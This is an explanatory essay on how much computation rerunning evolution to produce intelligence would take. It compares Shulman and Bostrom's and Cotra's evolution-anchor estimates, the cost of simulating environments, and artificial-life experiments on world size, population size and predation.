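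At best, these estimates show how much scale was enough. They cannot show the separate effects of area, population and richness, because Earth had a great deal of all three and there is no smaller Earth to compare it with.

### Counting the neurons

Shulman and Bostrom (2012), in *How Hard is Artificial Intelligence?*, estimated that about 10¹⁹ insects are alive at one time. They assumed that each has 10⁵ neurons, as many as a fruit fly, although most smaller insects may have only a few thousand. That makes 10²⁴ neurons, which they raised to 10²⁵ to cover all other animals. Humans hardly affect the total, because before farming there were fewer than 10⁷ people, with fewer than 10¹⁸ neurons between them.

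The next factor is the number of operations needed to simulate one neuron for one second. A very simple model takes about 1,000, and a model with realistic electrical behaviour takes 1.2 million. Still more detailed models take 1,000 to 10,000 times as many as that, while models that treat groups of neurons together could take 100 to 1,000 times fewer than the simple one. The range is roughly 1 to 10¹⁰ operations.

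Shulman and Bostrom allowed a billion years, or about 3 × 10¹⁶ seconds, which is longer than nervous systems have existed. Multiplying the three factors gives

10²⁵ × (1 to 10¹⁰) × 3 × 10¹⁶ = 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ FLOP.

They published the result as the speed a computer would need to finish the computation in one year, 10³¹ to 10⁴⁴ operations per second. A year has about 3 × 10⁷ seconds, so the top of their range matches the total above, but the bottom is about a thousand times lower than their inputs imply. Bostrom repeated the range in his 2014 book *Superintelligence*.

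Ajeya Cotra made a simpler estimate in a 2020 report that forecast when AI with an impact like that of the Industrial Revolution would become affordable to train. Cotra compared the computing required for training with six biological quantities. Epoch AI defines one of these, the evolution anchor, as the computation performed over evolution since the first neurons.

*A concern about the “evolutionary anchor” of Ajeya Cotra’s report* (Sempere, 2022) quotes Cotra's estimate of the computation performed by animal brains over evolution. Cotra assumed that 10²¹ animals were alive at any time and that the average ancestor had the brain of a nematode, a tiny worm whose brain performs about 10⁴ operations per second. Together, these brains would perform 10²⁵ operations per second. Neurons appeared about 600 million years ago, which Cotra rounded to 10¹⁶ seconds, so the total is 10⁴¹ FLOP. Cotra gave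 this anchor a weight of only 10% in the forecast.

The best-studied nematode has about 300 neurons, so Cotra's figures imply roughly 3 × 10²³ neurons, each performing about 30 operations per second. Eukaryote Writes Blog's *How many neurons are there?* supports the neuron count, estimating 10²³ to 10²⁴ for the whole Earth. Shulman and Bostrom's count is at least ten times higher, but this difference matters much less than their ten-billion-fold uncertainty about how much computation it takes to imitate a neuron.

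| Quantity | Shulman and Bostrom | Cotra |
|---|---|---|
| Animals alive at one time | 10¹⁹ insects, plus others | 10²¹ nematode-like animals |
| Neurons alive at one time | 10²⁵ | about 3 × 10²³ (implied) |
| Operations per neuron per second | 1 to 10¹⁰ | about 30 (implied) |
| Duration in seconds | 3 × 10¹⁶ | 10¹⁶ |
| Total FLOP, from these inputs | 3 × 10⁴¹ to 3 × 10⁵¹ | 10⁴¹ |

### How far training runs fall short

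In the comments on *Superintelligence Reading Group 3* (Grace, 2014), the AI researcher Paul Christiano compared Bostrom's range with the amount of computation money could buy. Christiano guessed that a successful rerun of evolution would be worth about $500 billion, enough to pay for some 10,000 very large supercomputers for a year. They would perform about 3 × 10²⁷ operations, which he estimated was 10 to 20 orders of magnitude too few.

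Hardware has improved much since then. A million AI chips, each performing 10¹⁵ useful operations per second, would match Christiano's total in about 35 days and perform nearly 10²⁸ operations in 100 days. If the largest training runs of 2026 are roughly that size, Cotra's total is still about ten trillion times larger, and a hundredfold error either way would not eliminate the difference.

Raw operation counts understate progress. Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* points out that better algorithms have made each operation more valuable in training. Language models have needed only a tiny fraction of the computation evolution used, but they start from human text, so the estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP remains relevant to agents that start from nothing.

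### The cost of the surroundings

Both estimates count only the computation done by brains. Shulman and Bostrom acknowledged that the fitness function, the test that determines which candidates reproduce, usually takes the most computation in artificial evolution. In nature that test is an animal's whole life, and nobody has to compute it. They thought a designer could test an animal's competence with far fewer operations than its brain would perform in a lifetime, perhaps in an abstract world unlike the one in which humans evolved.

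Cotra also added no computing for simulating the surroundings. Cotra thought that running the agent would probably take more computing than running its world, partly because the programs that played video games used about as much computing as the games did.

Sempere objected that calculating how an animal's neurons will fire requires calculating what the animal sees and touches. Simulating a simple world might take little computation, since the game Minecraft needs only about 5 × 10¹¹ operations per second. But simulating a world as large and detailed as Earth could be beyond any existing supercomputer. Sempere cited a £1.2 billion machine built to simulate the atmosphere alone.

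Ahuja and Schmidt, in *Revisiting the Evolution Anchor in the Biological Anchors Report*, estimated how much compute simulating the environment would add. Running the hardware for one copy of Minecraft for a billion years takes about 5 × 10²⁷ FLOP, and running it for one global atmospheric simulation takes about 4 × 10²⁹ FLOP. Both are negligible compared with the evolution anchor's estimate of 10⁴¹ FLOP.

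But one copy of Minecraft does not contain 10²¹ animals. If every animal in Cotra's estimate needed surroundings as detailed as one copy of the game, simulating the surroundings would take 5 × 10⁴⁸ FLOP, or 50 million times as much as the brains. If only ten billion large animals needed them, the total would fall to 5 × 10³⁷ FLOP and would again be negligible. The compute required therefore depends on how detailed the small animals' surroundings must be.

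The simulation required also depends on what the agents must be able to do. In a grid world, picking up a stone can be a single change to a list of possessions. For an agent to discover how to chip the stone into a blade, the world must simulate forces, friction and fracture at many points, many times a second. If other species matter too, the simulation must also include each one's brain, body and contact with the ground, water and prey.

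The most extreme proposal, from a blogger known as Meandering Moose, is to simulate every molecule. Ahuja and Schmidt report the calculation as 10¹⁰ people with 10²⁸ atoms each, multiplied by a million to cover other life and the environment, and then by 10¹⁶ seconds, which gives 10⁶⁰ FLOP. The calculation allows one operation per atom per second, which they consider far too few. Simulating molecules instead of brains alone thus raises the estimate by at least 19 orders of magnitude, more than all the uncertainty about neurons.

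Shulman and Bostrom considered using robots in the real world, where physics would not have to be simulated. The robots would have to survive and reproduce in real time, so important evolutionary developments might take millions of years.

The forecaster Ege Erdil started from Earth's energy supply, about 4 × 10²⁴ joules a year, to avoid having to count neurons or atoms. Erasing one bit of information takes a minimum amount of energy, the Landauer limit, and at Earth's temperature this supply is enough for about 10⁴⁵ erasures a year. Erdil assumed that each operation takes 100 to 1,000 erasures, then reduced the total further because real systems are inefficient and most of the energy goes to other things. That left 10³⁶ operations a year, or 10⁴⁵ over a billion years.

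Ahuja and Schmidt replaced the theoretical limit with the efficiency of a human brain or body, which lowered the bound to 6 × 10⁴⁰ or 2 × 10⁴⁰ FLOP. These figures are close to Cotra's, but they limit only how much computing living things could have done. A computer may need more energy to simulate a falling leaf than the leaf needs to fall, so Earth's energy supply does not limit how much computing a simulation of Earth would require.

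### Whether Earth was lucky

Even a perfect simulation of Earth might not produce intelligence again. Ngo pointed out that any intelligent observer will find that its own planet produced intelligence, however rarely such planets do. In *Superintelligence*, Bostrom imagined that intelligence arises on only one in 10³⁰ planets with simple life. Researchers might then need about 10³⁰ simulations, which would raise Cotra's estimate from 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10⁷¹.

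Shulman and Bostrom found that the strength of this objection depends on an unsettled question about how to reason from one's own existence. Under the self-indication assumption, observers should favour theories on which more observers like them exist. This makes it overwhelmingly likely that observers evolve easily, because they would then exist on many more planets. But the assumption also implies that anyone who thinks there is any chance that infinitely many observers exist should be certain that they do, which many people find hard to accept.

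Under the rival self-sampling assumption, observers should reason as if they were randomly selected from all observers of some kind. Every evolved civilisation will find that intelligence evolved in its own past, whether that outcome is common or rare, so the existence of humans is no evidence about the odds. The evidence has to come from events that were not necessary for humans to exist.

Convergent evolution, in which separate lineages independently develop the same ability, provides some evidence of how readily intelligence evolves. The last common ancestor of humans and octopuses was a tiny wormlike creature that lived at least 560 million years ago and had an extremely primitive nervous system. Octopuses nevertheless developed memory, visual communication and tool use. Crows, whose lineage split from that of humans about 300 million years ago, make tools and deceive one another to protect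 their food stores. Elephants, whose lineage split off about 100 million years ago, may be comparable in intelligence to non-human great apes.

Humans would exist even if none of these animals had become clever, so selection effects do not explain the animals' intelligence. Their intelligence is good evidence that sophisticated learning is not extraordinarily hard to evolve once simple nervous systems exist. It is much weaker evidence about how hard it is to evolve nervous systems, which Shulman and Bostrom treat as having evolved only once. The animals' common ancestor may also have had some obscure mechanism that was very unlikely to evolve and that all its clever descendants needed. Eyes, for example, evolved in many lineages, but all use light-sensitive proteins inherited from a shared ancestor.

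Only one lineage has gone from the intelligence of a crow or an elephant to that of a human. Shulman and Bostrom noted that this does not necessarily mean the step was hard, since the first species to take it may prevent others from following. An octopus's kind of intelligence may also be impossible to build up to the human level, just as a chess program cannot easily be turned into a scientist.

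The timing of evolution provides separate evidence about how hard it is for intelligence to evolve. A step is hard if it would usually take longer than a planet stays habitable. If intelligence required n hard steps and arose within a habitable period of length T, the chance that it arose by time t is about (t/T)ⁿ. Humans appeared after roughly 4.4 billion of Earth's 5.5 billion habitable years, so t/T is 0.8. The chance of arriving this early is 21% with seven hard steps and about 1 in 70,000 with fifty, so a long chain of hard steps is unlikely.

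Earth's evolutionary record could look much the same whether its hard steps were moderately or extremely improbable. Shulman and Bostrom quote the economist Robin Hanson's analogy of someone who has one hour to pick five locks. In the rare cases where all five open in time, a lock that normally takes 100 hours opens about as quickly as one that normally takes 10.

While success is still unlikely, the chance of completing n hard steps in time t is proportional to tⁿ. If there are six steps, running one world ten times longer raises the chance a millionfold, while running ten separate worlds raises it only tenfold. Partly for this reason, Erdil put the correction for luck at no more than six orders of magnitude, even though in the model he used an expanding civilisation arises on only one planet in 10²⁰. This correction raises Cotra's total to at most 10⁴⁷ FLOP. Erdil also argued that no correction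 is needed if the important abilities all appeared within the last 10 million years, because hard steps in the model are hundreds of millions of years apart.

Earth's history may also exaggerate how much catastrophe an evolving population can usually withstand, because intelligent observers can only look back on disasters their ancestors survived, perhaps by luck.

### What designers could leave out

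Designers do not have to repeat everything evolution did. Computers run on electricity, so nobody has to evolve the chemistry that powers a cell. Much natural selection also acted on traits unrelated to intelligence, such as immune defenses against parasites. A designer could select directly for problem-solving and make the tests gradually harder. Cotra added that natural populations were probably much larger than an efficient search would need, and that artificial tests could be far less noisy than survival in the wild.

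A designer could also make the world safer than nature. Shulman and Bostrom noted that excessive danger reduces the value of intelligence, so evolution may have succeeded despite some of nature's dangers. They thought the total savings could be 5, 10 or even 25 orders of magnitude, and saw no good way to choose between these figures.

Savings of 25 orders of magnitude would reduce 10⁴¹ FLOP to 10¹⁶, which a single modern chip could perform in about ten seconds. Savings of five orders would leave 10³⁶, still about a hundred million times the million-chip run. The savings are uncertain because nobody knows which features of the ancestral world mattered. A commenter in Grace's reading group suggested that humans became intelligent by both cooperating and competing with equally intelligent humans, and asked what series of artificial problems could have the same effect.

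Ahuja and Schmidt spent about 15 hours looking for the least detailed world that might still produce intelligence. They considered simulating only what human senses can detect, but this would leave out microorganisms, which shaped human evolution without being visible. They gave up partly because simplifying the world would undermine the reason for using evolution as a guide. Intelligence did evolve on Earth, but an estimate for a simpler world depends on a guess about which details can safely be left out.

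## Evolution experiments that vary the size of the world

Researchers can run simulated evolution on maps of different sizes and compare the results, which they can't do with the real Earth. Bejjani and colleagues made the most direct comparison of this kind, using square worlds that ranged from 64 by 64 cells to 1,024 by 1,024.

These agents have no reward function, so a behaviour spreads only if it helps them gather enough water, energy and biomass to have more children. At the start, a quarter of the cells contain biomass, which slowly produces energy by photosynthesis. Agents carry the biomass they eat until they die, when it returns to the ground. They can turn energy into health, and in some worlds they can attack. An attack does 10 points of damage, enough to kill any agent within reach.

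### How food ended up on dry land

In the Beach world, dry land borders the sea, and agents on land die if they go too long without water. Some agents could sense only the resources in their own cell. In a typical run with these agents on a map of 256 by 256 cells, all the agents that started on land died within 5,000 steps, while those in the water multiplied.

Occasionally an agent wandered ashore, failed to find its way back and died, leaving its biomass on land. By 50,000 steps these deaths had nearly doubled the uneaten biomass there. Agents in the water no longer found enough biomass to reproduce, so the population shrank. By 125,000 steps almost all the biomass was on land, and the last agent died at around 185,000 steps.

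In a second run, the agents also had a compass. The same decline began, but at around 150,000 steps some agents started to walk inland, eat and return to the sea. Bejjani and colleagues call this mining. The miners cleared the whole beach by 200,000 steps, and the population survived to the end of the run at 2 million steps.

A miner without memory can still behave sensibly if its current state provides enough information. For example, it could head inland when it has plenty of water and toward the sea when it is running low. Such a rule changes only over generations, so if the sea moved to the other side of the map, the miner would walk the wrong way until it died.

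The researchers counted a run as mining if the uneaten biomass on land fell by at least 10%. They ran each combination of world size and sensors four times.

| World (cells) | Starting agents | Mined, with compass | Died out, with compass | Mined, no compass | Died out, no compass |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 64 × 64 | 128 | 2 of 4 | 3 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 128 × 128 | 512 | 3 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
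| 256 × 256 | 2,048 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 512 × 512 | 8,192 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 4 of 4 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 32,768 | 4 of 4 | 0 of 4 | 1 of 4 | 0 of 4 |

In the smallest world, two populations discovered mining and three died out, so at least one died out despite mining. In the largest world, all four populations without a compass lasted 2 million steps, although only one mined. Populations in a large world could therefore survive for a long time without solving the problem that killed populations in smaller worlds.

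Four runs are too few to locate a threshold. If mining had a 47% chance of emerging in each run, it would emerge in all four about 5% of the time. When the researchers later ran 16 worlds of 256 by 256 cells with compasses, mining emerged in 15.

A larger comparison covered two world sizes, with 128 runs at 128 by 128 cells and 64 runs at 512 by 512. Half of the runs at each size used a compass. In a Cox model, which compares how quickly events happen in different groups, a population in the larger world was at any given moment about 25 times less likely to die out and about six times more likely to start mining. The 95% confidence interval for the second figure runs from 3.6 to 10.2, so mining clearly appears sooner in large worlds. A compass had a much larger effect on mining than world size did, raising its rate by a factor of about 35.

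Survival also depended on the shape of the land. On 512 by 512 maps, all four compass populations survived on an island and on an isthmus, but two of four died out around a lake and one of four beside a channel. The researchers suggest that on an island or isthmus an agent can always reach water by walking straight east or west, whereas no rule this simple works in the other two worlds. All four maps were the same size, so even a large world does not guarantee that evolution will find a solution that is harder to express.

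### Whether a large world is just many small ones

A single run in a large world might look more reliable only because it averages over many local chance events. To test this, the team divided the same total area and number of starting agents in three ways: 4 worlds of 512 by 512 cells, 16 of 256 by 256, and 64 of 128 by 128. If averaging were the only effect of size, a similar share of runs should have succeeded under each division.

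When agents had a compass, mining appeared in all of the largest worlds, and none of their populations died out. In the smallest worlds, mining did not appear reliably, and many populations died out. The researchers concluded that a larger world changes the ecology itself, for example by keeping a wider variety of policies alive.

The result rules out simple averaging, but the large world may do better only because its parts are connected, with each part no more likely to invent anything than a small world is. If a patch of 128 by 128 cells has a 30% chance of producing miners on its own, then a world of 512 by 512 cells has 16 such chances. The probability that at least one patch succeeds is 1 − 0.7¹⁶, or 99.7%. The miners' descendants can then spread across the map, including into areas where everyone has died. Sixty-four separate worlds with the same 30% chance would produce about 19 mining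 populations, but these could not spread to the other 45 worlds.

The sixfold increase in the rate of mining fits this account. The larger world has 16 times the area and started with 16 times as many agents, so if it acted as 16 independent searches, it would produce a first miner up to 16 times as quickly. The measured increase may be smaller because a run counts only once miners have cleared a tenth of all the biomass on land, which takes longer on a longer beach.

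A designer who needs only one successful population could therefore also get it from a batch of small worlds. But small worlds used the hardware less efficiently. On one graphics processor, a full Beach run took about 2.9 hours at 512 by 512 cells and 1.0 hour at 128 by 128. Four large runs have the same total number of cells as 64 small ones, but the large runs would take about 12 hours and the small ones up to 64 hours.

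### Space or numbers

The design's main weakness is that area and population grew together. A larger population has more births, and so more mutations for selection to work on, while in a larger area a harmful or mediocre policy takes longer to spread everywhere. Either effect could explain why mining was more reliable, and the main experiments cannot separate them.

In the experiments that kept the map at 256 by 256 cells, changing the initial number of agents made no significant difference to mining or extinction. This is weak evidence about the effect of population size, because the populations soon converged to similar sizes. The food supply had a clear effect. In worlds with more biomass, and so larger populations, agents mined more consistently and extinction was less common.

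This suggests that the number of agents matters even without extra space. But food also affects survival directly, since agents can survive mistakes when food is plentiful that would otherwise starve them. A cleaner experiment would spread a fixed amount of food over maps of different sizes, so that the population stayed about the same while the space changed. Crowding would still fall as the map grew, but the number of agents would no longer explain the result.

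The effect of network size also depended on the size of the world. At 256 by 256 cells, every population with a small network of about 8,000 weights died out, as did half of those with a large network of about 78,000. At 512 by 512, populations with either network mined consistently. The researchers suggest that a small network has few good settings and a large one has too many settings to search, so both need more attempts than a small world allows. A behaviour may therefore fail to appear in a small world because the search was too short, even if the world rewards it and the network can produce it.

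In *What Happens When AI Isn’t Trained, But Evolves?*, John (2026) quotes Aaron Walsman, who led the project, as saying, "When the population is larger, you're less likely to get wiped out" early on. This explains why larger populations are more likely to survive, but it does not imply that their agents can do more than the survivors in small populations.

### Sight and attack

In another set of experiments, the whole map was ocean, so thirst was not a problem, and agents could attack one another. Some agents could see the 7 by 7 cells around them, while others were blind but had a compass. The table gives averages over each run, with agents per 100 cells calculated from the average populations.

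| World (cells) | Average population, sighted | Average population, blind | Agents per 100 cells, sighted | Agents per 100 cells, blind | Kills per attack, sighted | Kills per attack, blind |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 128 × 128 | 1,092 | 848 | 6.7 | 5.2 | 0.78 | 0.85 |
| 256 × 256 | 4,213 | 2,473 | 6.4 | 3.8 | 0.76 | 0.69 |
| 512 × 512 | 16,345 | 7,323 | 6.2 | 2.8 | 0.75 | 0.38 |
| 1,024 × 1,024 | 63,198 | 22,788 | 6.0 | 2.2 | 0.73 | 0.24 |

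Bejjani and colleagues concluded that vision becomes more valuable as the world grows. Sighted populations were 1.3 times as large as blind ones in the smallest of these worlds and 2.8 times as large in the largest. Sighted agents also spent less time moving and more time eating, and their populations were steadier.

But the gap widened because blind agents did worse in larger worlds, not because sighted agents did better. The sighted agents' numbers per cell fell slightly as the world grew, and their attacks were about equally deadly at every size. One likely reason the blind agents did worse is that they tended to gather in the corners of the map. A larger square map still has only four corners, so agents that stay in them leave more of it unused. If that is the explanation, the weakness of a poor strategy is harder to see in a small world, and the sighted agents did not need a large world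 to evolve their skill.

The blind agents' high kill rates in small worlds are hard to interpret. One attack can kill several agents, and two of the blind runs averaged more than one kill per attack. Some high rates occurred when blind agents had crowded together, so that even an unaimed attack would hit another agent.

Agents with a view of 3 by 3 cells behaved much like blind agents. Larger views helped, but 9 by 9 was no better than 7 by 7. The researchers think distant cells were of little use to agents without memory, because something seen at the edge of a 9 by 9 view would rarely change the best next action. Making the world richer, for example by adding distant landmarks, would likewise not help an agent that forgets them as soon as they are out of sight.

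The team also changed the danger directly by halving the damage of an attack, so that one blow no longer killed a healthy agent. This made attacks rarer and less effective. Populations grew, and agents spent more time moving and eating. Halving the damage again had little further effect. Deadlier attacks thus produced more skilled attackers, but the skill was specific to that hazard, and no test showed that it helped with anything else.

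### Changing the population without changing the space

LaBar and Adami (2016), in *Different Evolutionary Paths to Complexity for Small and Large Populations*, came closer to isolating population size. They used Avida, a system in which short computer programs copy themselves and compete for processor time. Other researchers have used it to study predators and parasites. A program reproduces faster if it can perform certain logical operations on numbers, and each operation counts as one trait. LaBar and Adami placed each offspring at a random position anywhere in the population, so distance had no effect and larger populations differed from smaller ones only in size.

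One experiment evolved populations of 10, 100, 1,000 and 10,000 programs for 250,000 generations, with 100 populations of each size. Every population started from a minimal program of 15 instructions. Larger populations did not consistently evolve more traits. The median number of traits at the end was four for surviving populations of 10, zero for populations of 100, and one for populations of 1,000 and 10,000.

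The smallest populations benefited from weak selection. In a population of N programs, chance largely decides whether a mutation spreads if it changes reproductive success by less than about 1/N. A mutation that slows reproduction by 5% can easily take over a population of 10 programs, but almost certainly won't take over one of 10,000. Many of the mutations that took over in small populations lengthened the program and slightly reduced its reproductive success, and later mutations could turn the extra instructions into something useful. Large populations instead grew longer programs by finding the rare additions that helped immediately.

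This came with a high risk of extinction for the smallest populations. Of the 100 populations with 10 programs, 47 died out, compared with one of those with 20 and none of those with 30 or more. LaBar and Adami left the extinct populations out of their averages. If we count those 47 as having no traits, the median of all 100 depends on the third and fourth weakest survivors, and a typical population of 10 looks much less impressive.

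The advantage also depended on which kinds of mutation were most common. When deletions were nine times as common as insertions, programs in small populations no longer grew, and only the largest populations evolved a median of more than zero traits. Whether a small population helps or hinders evolution therefore depends on details unrelated to food or danger.

In *A system for studying evolution of life-like virtual organisms*, larger populations improved faster and reached a higher plateau, but only up to about 1,000 organisms. Populations above that size all evolved in much the same way, apparently because 1,000 organisms were enough to find what that particular world rewarded.

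These populations are small by biological standards. *Trackable Agent-based Evolution Models at Wafer Scale* (2024) compares a typical Avida population of 10,000 with an effective population of 30 million in each flask of a long-running experiment on bacteria. Avida's generations are so much shorter that the two systems have a similar number of births per day. But its small populations may limit the ecological interactions that can develop, because these depend on how many organisms are alive at once.

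The agents in *JaxLife* (Lu, Beukman and colleagues, 2024) have memory, so they can respond differently when they meet the same situation twice. They share their world with robots that they can program by sending messages. Lu and colleagues hoped that agents in such a world might eventually develop technology and culture. They ran the simulation for 65,536 steps with different numbers of agents, from 32 to 256, to estimate how the results would change with more computing.

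No meaningful pattern appeared with few agents, but larger populations altered the land in long diagonal stripes where food grew, and travelled along them. The robots moved along the same stripes and helped make the ground fertile. This looks like a simple form of farming that needed a minimum number of agents.

Energy use per agent hardly changed as the population grew from 32 to just under 256. With 256 agents, it alternately rose and collapsed because the agents exhausted their main source of food, and the land became less fertile over time. In smaller populations, messages from other agents gradually gained influence over what an agent did. With 256 agents, that influence stayed near zero, possibly because so many messages were unreliable that following them wasn't worthwhile. Lu and colleagues also found that results could vary wildly with the starting conditions, which makes it hard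 to infer a trend from a few population sizes.

### Complexity in Geb

None of these experiments shows whether ever larger worlds would keep producing more complicated agents. Channon studied this question in *Maximum Individual Complexity is Indefinitely Scalable in Geb*, using a system in which agents move around a square world and fight, flee, follow and imitate one another. Their genes control how their neural networks grow. The designer sets no goal, so an agent's success depends on the agents around it, which keep evolving.

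Channon varied two limits: the length of the world (10, 20, 40 or 80 cells) and the maximum number of neurons per agent (20, 40, 80 or 160). A world of length L can hold at most L² agents, so the maximum population ranged from 100 to 6,400. Channon ran each of the 16 combinations 20 times and measured complexity as the number of different genes that helped to build an agent's network. Each run's score came from the most complex agent alive.

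Raising only the neuron limit or only the world length soon stopped increasing complexity. When both rose together, complexity kept increasing throughout the tested range, in proportion to the logarithm of the scale. This rules out two trivial explanations. If extra neurons had merely left room for useless genes to pile up, raising the neuron limit alone would have been enough. Raising the world length alone would have been enough if larger populations had merely given more chances to find an unusually complex agent.

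A single formula fits the results closely. If N is the neuron limit, and a and b are constants chosen to fit the data, then

complexity ≈ a + b × ln(LN/(L + N)).

With L and N both at 20, the fraction LN/(L + N) is 10. Raising L to 80 increases it to 16, and even an infinitely long world would increase it only to 20. Raising both limits to 80 increases it to 40. The gain from an infinite world is therefore b × ln 2, or about 0.7b, while the gain from raising both limits fourfold is b × ln 4, or about 1.4b. Enlarging either the world or the agents' networks is of little use if the other stays too small.

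A tenfold larger population requires a world about 3.2 times as long, since 3.2² is about 10. If the neuron limit rises in the same proportion, complexity grows by b × ln 3.2, or about 1.15b genes. The gain is the same whether the population grows from 600 to 6,000 or from 6 million to 60 million, but each further tenfold increase requires ten times as many extra agents as the one before.

Channon's experiments covered a 64-fold range of populations, which corresponds to a gain of about 2.1b. Cotra's estimate of natural evolution assumed 10²¹ animals. If the same trend held from 6,400 agents to that number, the additional gain would be about 20b, only nine or ten times the gain within the tested range. Extrapolating that far is unreliable, but it shows why Channon thinks matching nature's complexity in a feasible time will almost certainly require a system whose complexity grows faster.

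Channon suggests that major transitions might make this possible. In nature, these include the origins of many-celled bodies, brains and culture, each of which opened new ways to become more complex. Simulations may have to begin with some of these transitions already in place.

Agents with more genes are not necessarily more capable. Channon acknowledges that behaviour in Geb is hard to interpret, so nobody has shown what the most complex agents could do that simpler ones could not. Changing the length of the world in Geb changes both its area and its maximum population, so Geb has the same confound as the Beach experiments.

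A newer system shows that neither size nor danger is enough. *A speciation simulation that partly passes open-endedness tests* (de Pinho and Sinapayen, 2026) studied the Tree of Life Simulation, where agents live on a 50-by-50 grid and get energy by eating one another. Agents inherit traits such as speed, lifespan and the kinds of prey they can detect. Predators and prey both evolve, so danger is always present and its form can keep changing.

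They ran the simulation 20 times for 2 million steps and tested whether evolution kept producing useful novelties. The basic test adds up how long each gene currently in the population has existed. The total seemed to grow without limit in 8 runs and levelled off in 4, and the trend was unclear in the other 8. But a gene can persist by luck, so a stricter test compares the real population with a copy in which births and deaths happen at random. By that measure, no run kept producing new genes that owed their success to selection.

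de Pinho and Sinapayen list the size of the map among the settings that might have held the simulation back. They also note that the test might give a different result if it tracked individuals or species instead of genes. But Geb has passed the stricter test, and its original world was only 20 cells long, with room for at most 400 agents. A small map is therefore not always the obstacle. Geb's agents can grow new network structure, while agents in the Tree of Life Simulation mostly adjust a short list of numbers, and this may matter more than the area.

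John reports that Walsman wonders whether a virtual octopus would need a huge world or could evolve in a small, well-designed one, and says nobody knows yet.

### Thresholds and slow growth

Mining went from unreliable to nearly certain over a modest range of world sizes, while complexity in Geb grew only with the logarithm of scale. These findings are compatible, partly because the experiments measured different things. Agents in the main Beach experiments had networks of about 22,000 weights at every world size. These networks were more likely to evolve mining in larger worlds, but nobody measured whether the agents there were more complex.

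A behaviour can seem to require a minimum world size even if nothing changes abruptly at that size, because gradual changes in two competing rates can sharply change how reliably the behaviour appears. Suppose a population either discovers mining or dies out, whichever happens first. In the comparison of 192 runs, moving from 128 by 128 cells to 512 by 512 multiplied the rate of mining by about 6 and the rate of extinction by 0.04. The odds of mining therefore rise by a factor of about 150 (6/0.04). If the odds were even in the small world, the chance of mining would rise from 50% to more than 99%. This is only a rough illustration, because mining itself helps to prevent extinction.

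Logarithmic growth can also produce thresholds. For example, if each tenfold increase in population added three useful genes, and a population of 1,000 could evolve agents with nine, then behaviours that need nine, twelve and fifteen genes would become possible at populations of 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000. An experimenter who watched for only one of these behaviours would see it appear suddenly at a certain scale, even though complexity rose smoothly.

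If both patterns hold, a few thousand agents could be ample for one behaviour, but that number would be a poor guide to the scale needed for the next. Better software reduces the computing needed for each agent but does not remove this problem. *Microcosmos* (Tensen, Regan and colleagues, 2026) presents a simulator for large populations of creatures made of elastic chains that swim through a thick fluid. The simulator's running time grows in proportion to the number of particles. If complexity in such a world grew as slowly as in Geb, each further gain of the same size would still take ten times as much computing as the one before.

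## Evolution experiments with predators and parasites

Bejjani and colleagues did not test whether their agents' skill at attacking helped with anything else. Two other teams kept the size of the world fixed, changed its dangers and looked for wider effects. Both used Avida, the system of self-copying programs in which LaBar and Adami compared population sizes.

An organism in Avida is a list of simple computer instructions, which serves as its genome. By running the list, it can sense its surroundings, do arithmetic, move or reproduce, depending on how the experimenter sets up the world. As in the worlds of Bejjani and colleagues, the experimenter does not score the organisms. Time is measured in updates, and each organism runs about 30 instructions per update.

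### Prey that evolved with predators

In *Behavioral Strategy Chases Promote the Evolution of Prey Intelligence*, Wagner, Zaman and colleagues (2013) evolved prey on a grid of 251 by 251 cells, with and without predators. They ran each version 30 times, each time for 2 million updates, or about 19,500 prey generations. Every run began with nine identical prey that wandered at random and tried to eat whatever they came across. Each prey had to eat ten units of food before it could reproduce. A cell held at most one unit, which took 100 updates to grow back.

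In the runs that allowed predation, predators evolved from prey. A mutation could add an attack instruction, and an organism that made a kill became a predator. It gained only a tenth of the food its victim had eaten, so it had to kill repeatedly before it could reproduce. Both predators and prey had sensors that could detect food and other organisms up to ten cells ahead, but a sensor reading was useless unless the genome also contained instructions that acted on it.

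Wagner and colleagues measured the share of the instructions an organism ran that used information from its sensors. By the end, this share averaged 9.4% in prey that had evolved with predators and 5.0% in prey that had evolved without them. The 95% confidence intervals, 7.0% to 12.0% and 3.8% to 6.1%, do not overlap. Adding barriers to the map had no detectable effect, but even the longest barriers covered only about 1.5% of the cells, so this is weak evidence about more cluttered worlds.

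To test whether the prey had gained more than an ability to escape, the researchers removed the predators. They matched every population that had evolved with predators against each of the 30 that had evolved without them, and let each pair compete for food for 200 generations. They switched off mutation so that the result depended on abilities the prey already had. The median population that had evolved with predators won 23.5 of its 30 contests, while the median population that had evolved without them won 7.

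The prey from the safe world lost even in the conditions in which they had evolved. When the researchers cut food regrowth by 75%, which was new to both groups, the prey from the dangerous world won by a wider margin. This held-out test shows that abilities evolved under threat also helped with foraging. The test was fairly easy, though, because the map, food and sensors were familiar.

Part of the advantage came from better use of the senses. The researchers altered the sensors so that they never detected food, then measured how much the prey ate relative to the time they took to reproduce. This measure fell by 9.8% in prey that had evolved with predators and hardly changed in prey that had evolved without them. Wagner and colleagues suggest that evolution reused the instructions for sensing and fleeing to build those for sensing and fetching. Needing to find food may also help prey evolve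 to avoid predators. In a separate experiment, prey that did not need to find food evolved to be worse at avoiding predators, although the researchers urged caution because the two worlds differed in several ways.

Movement may explain some of the advantage too. In the safe world, every population kept its ancestors' habit of moving little. With predators, 27 of 30 populations evolved to move much more, and an animal that keeps moving also reaches more uneaten food. The researchers think the two ways of life were separated by a behavioural "valley" of intermediate strategies that did worse than either. This resembles what Ngo called a hard path. Predators may have helped prey across the valley by making it dangerous to stay put, which would be a narrower benefit than greater intelligence.

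Food scarcity was probably not the main pressure in these worlds. The map could supply about 630 units of food per update if prey ate each unit as soon as it grew back. A population of 700 prey, reproducing at the observed rate of once every 102 updates, needed only about 70 units per update, though the prey still had to find them.

The researchers limited populations without predators to 700 organisms. In the runs with predators, attacks failed whenever there were fewer than 700 prey. These rules kept prey numbers similar with and without predators, but also prevented predators from wiping out their prey. Without this protection, predators might have eaten all the prey before either side evolved much skill. The experiment can therefore show how predators affect prey whose survival as a population is guaranteed, but not how large a world must be for predators and prey to survive together.

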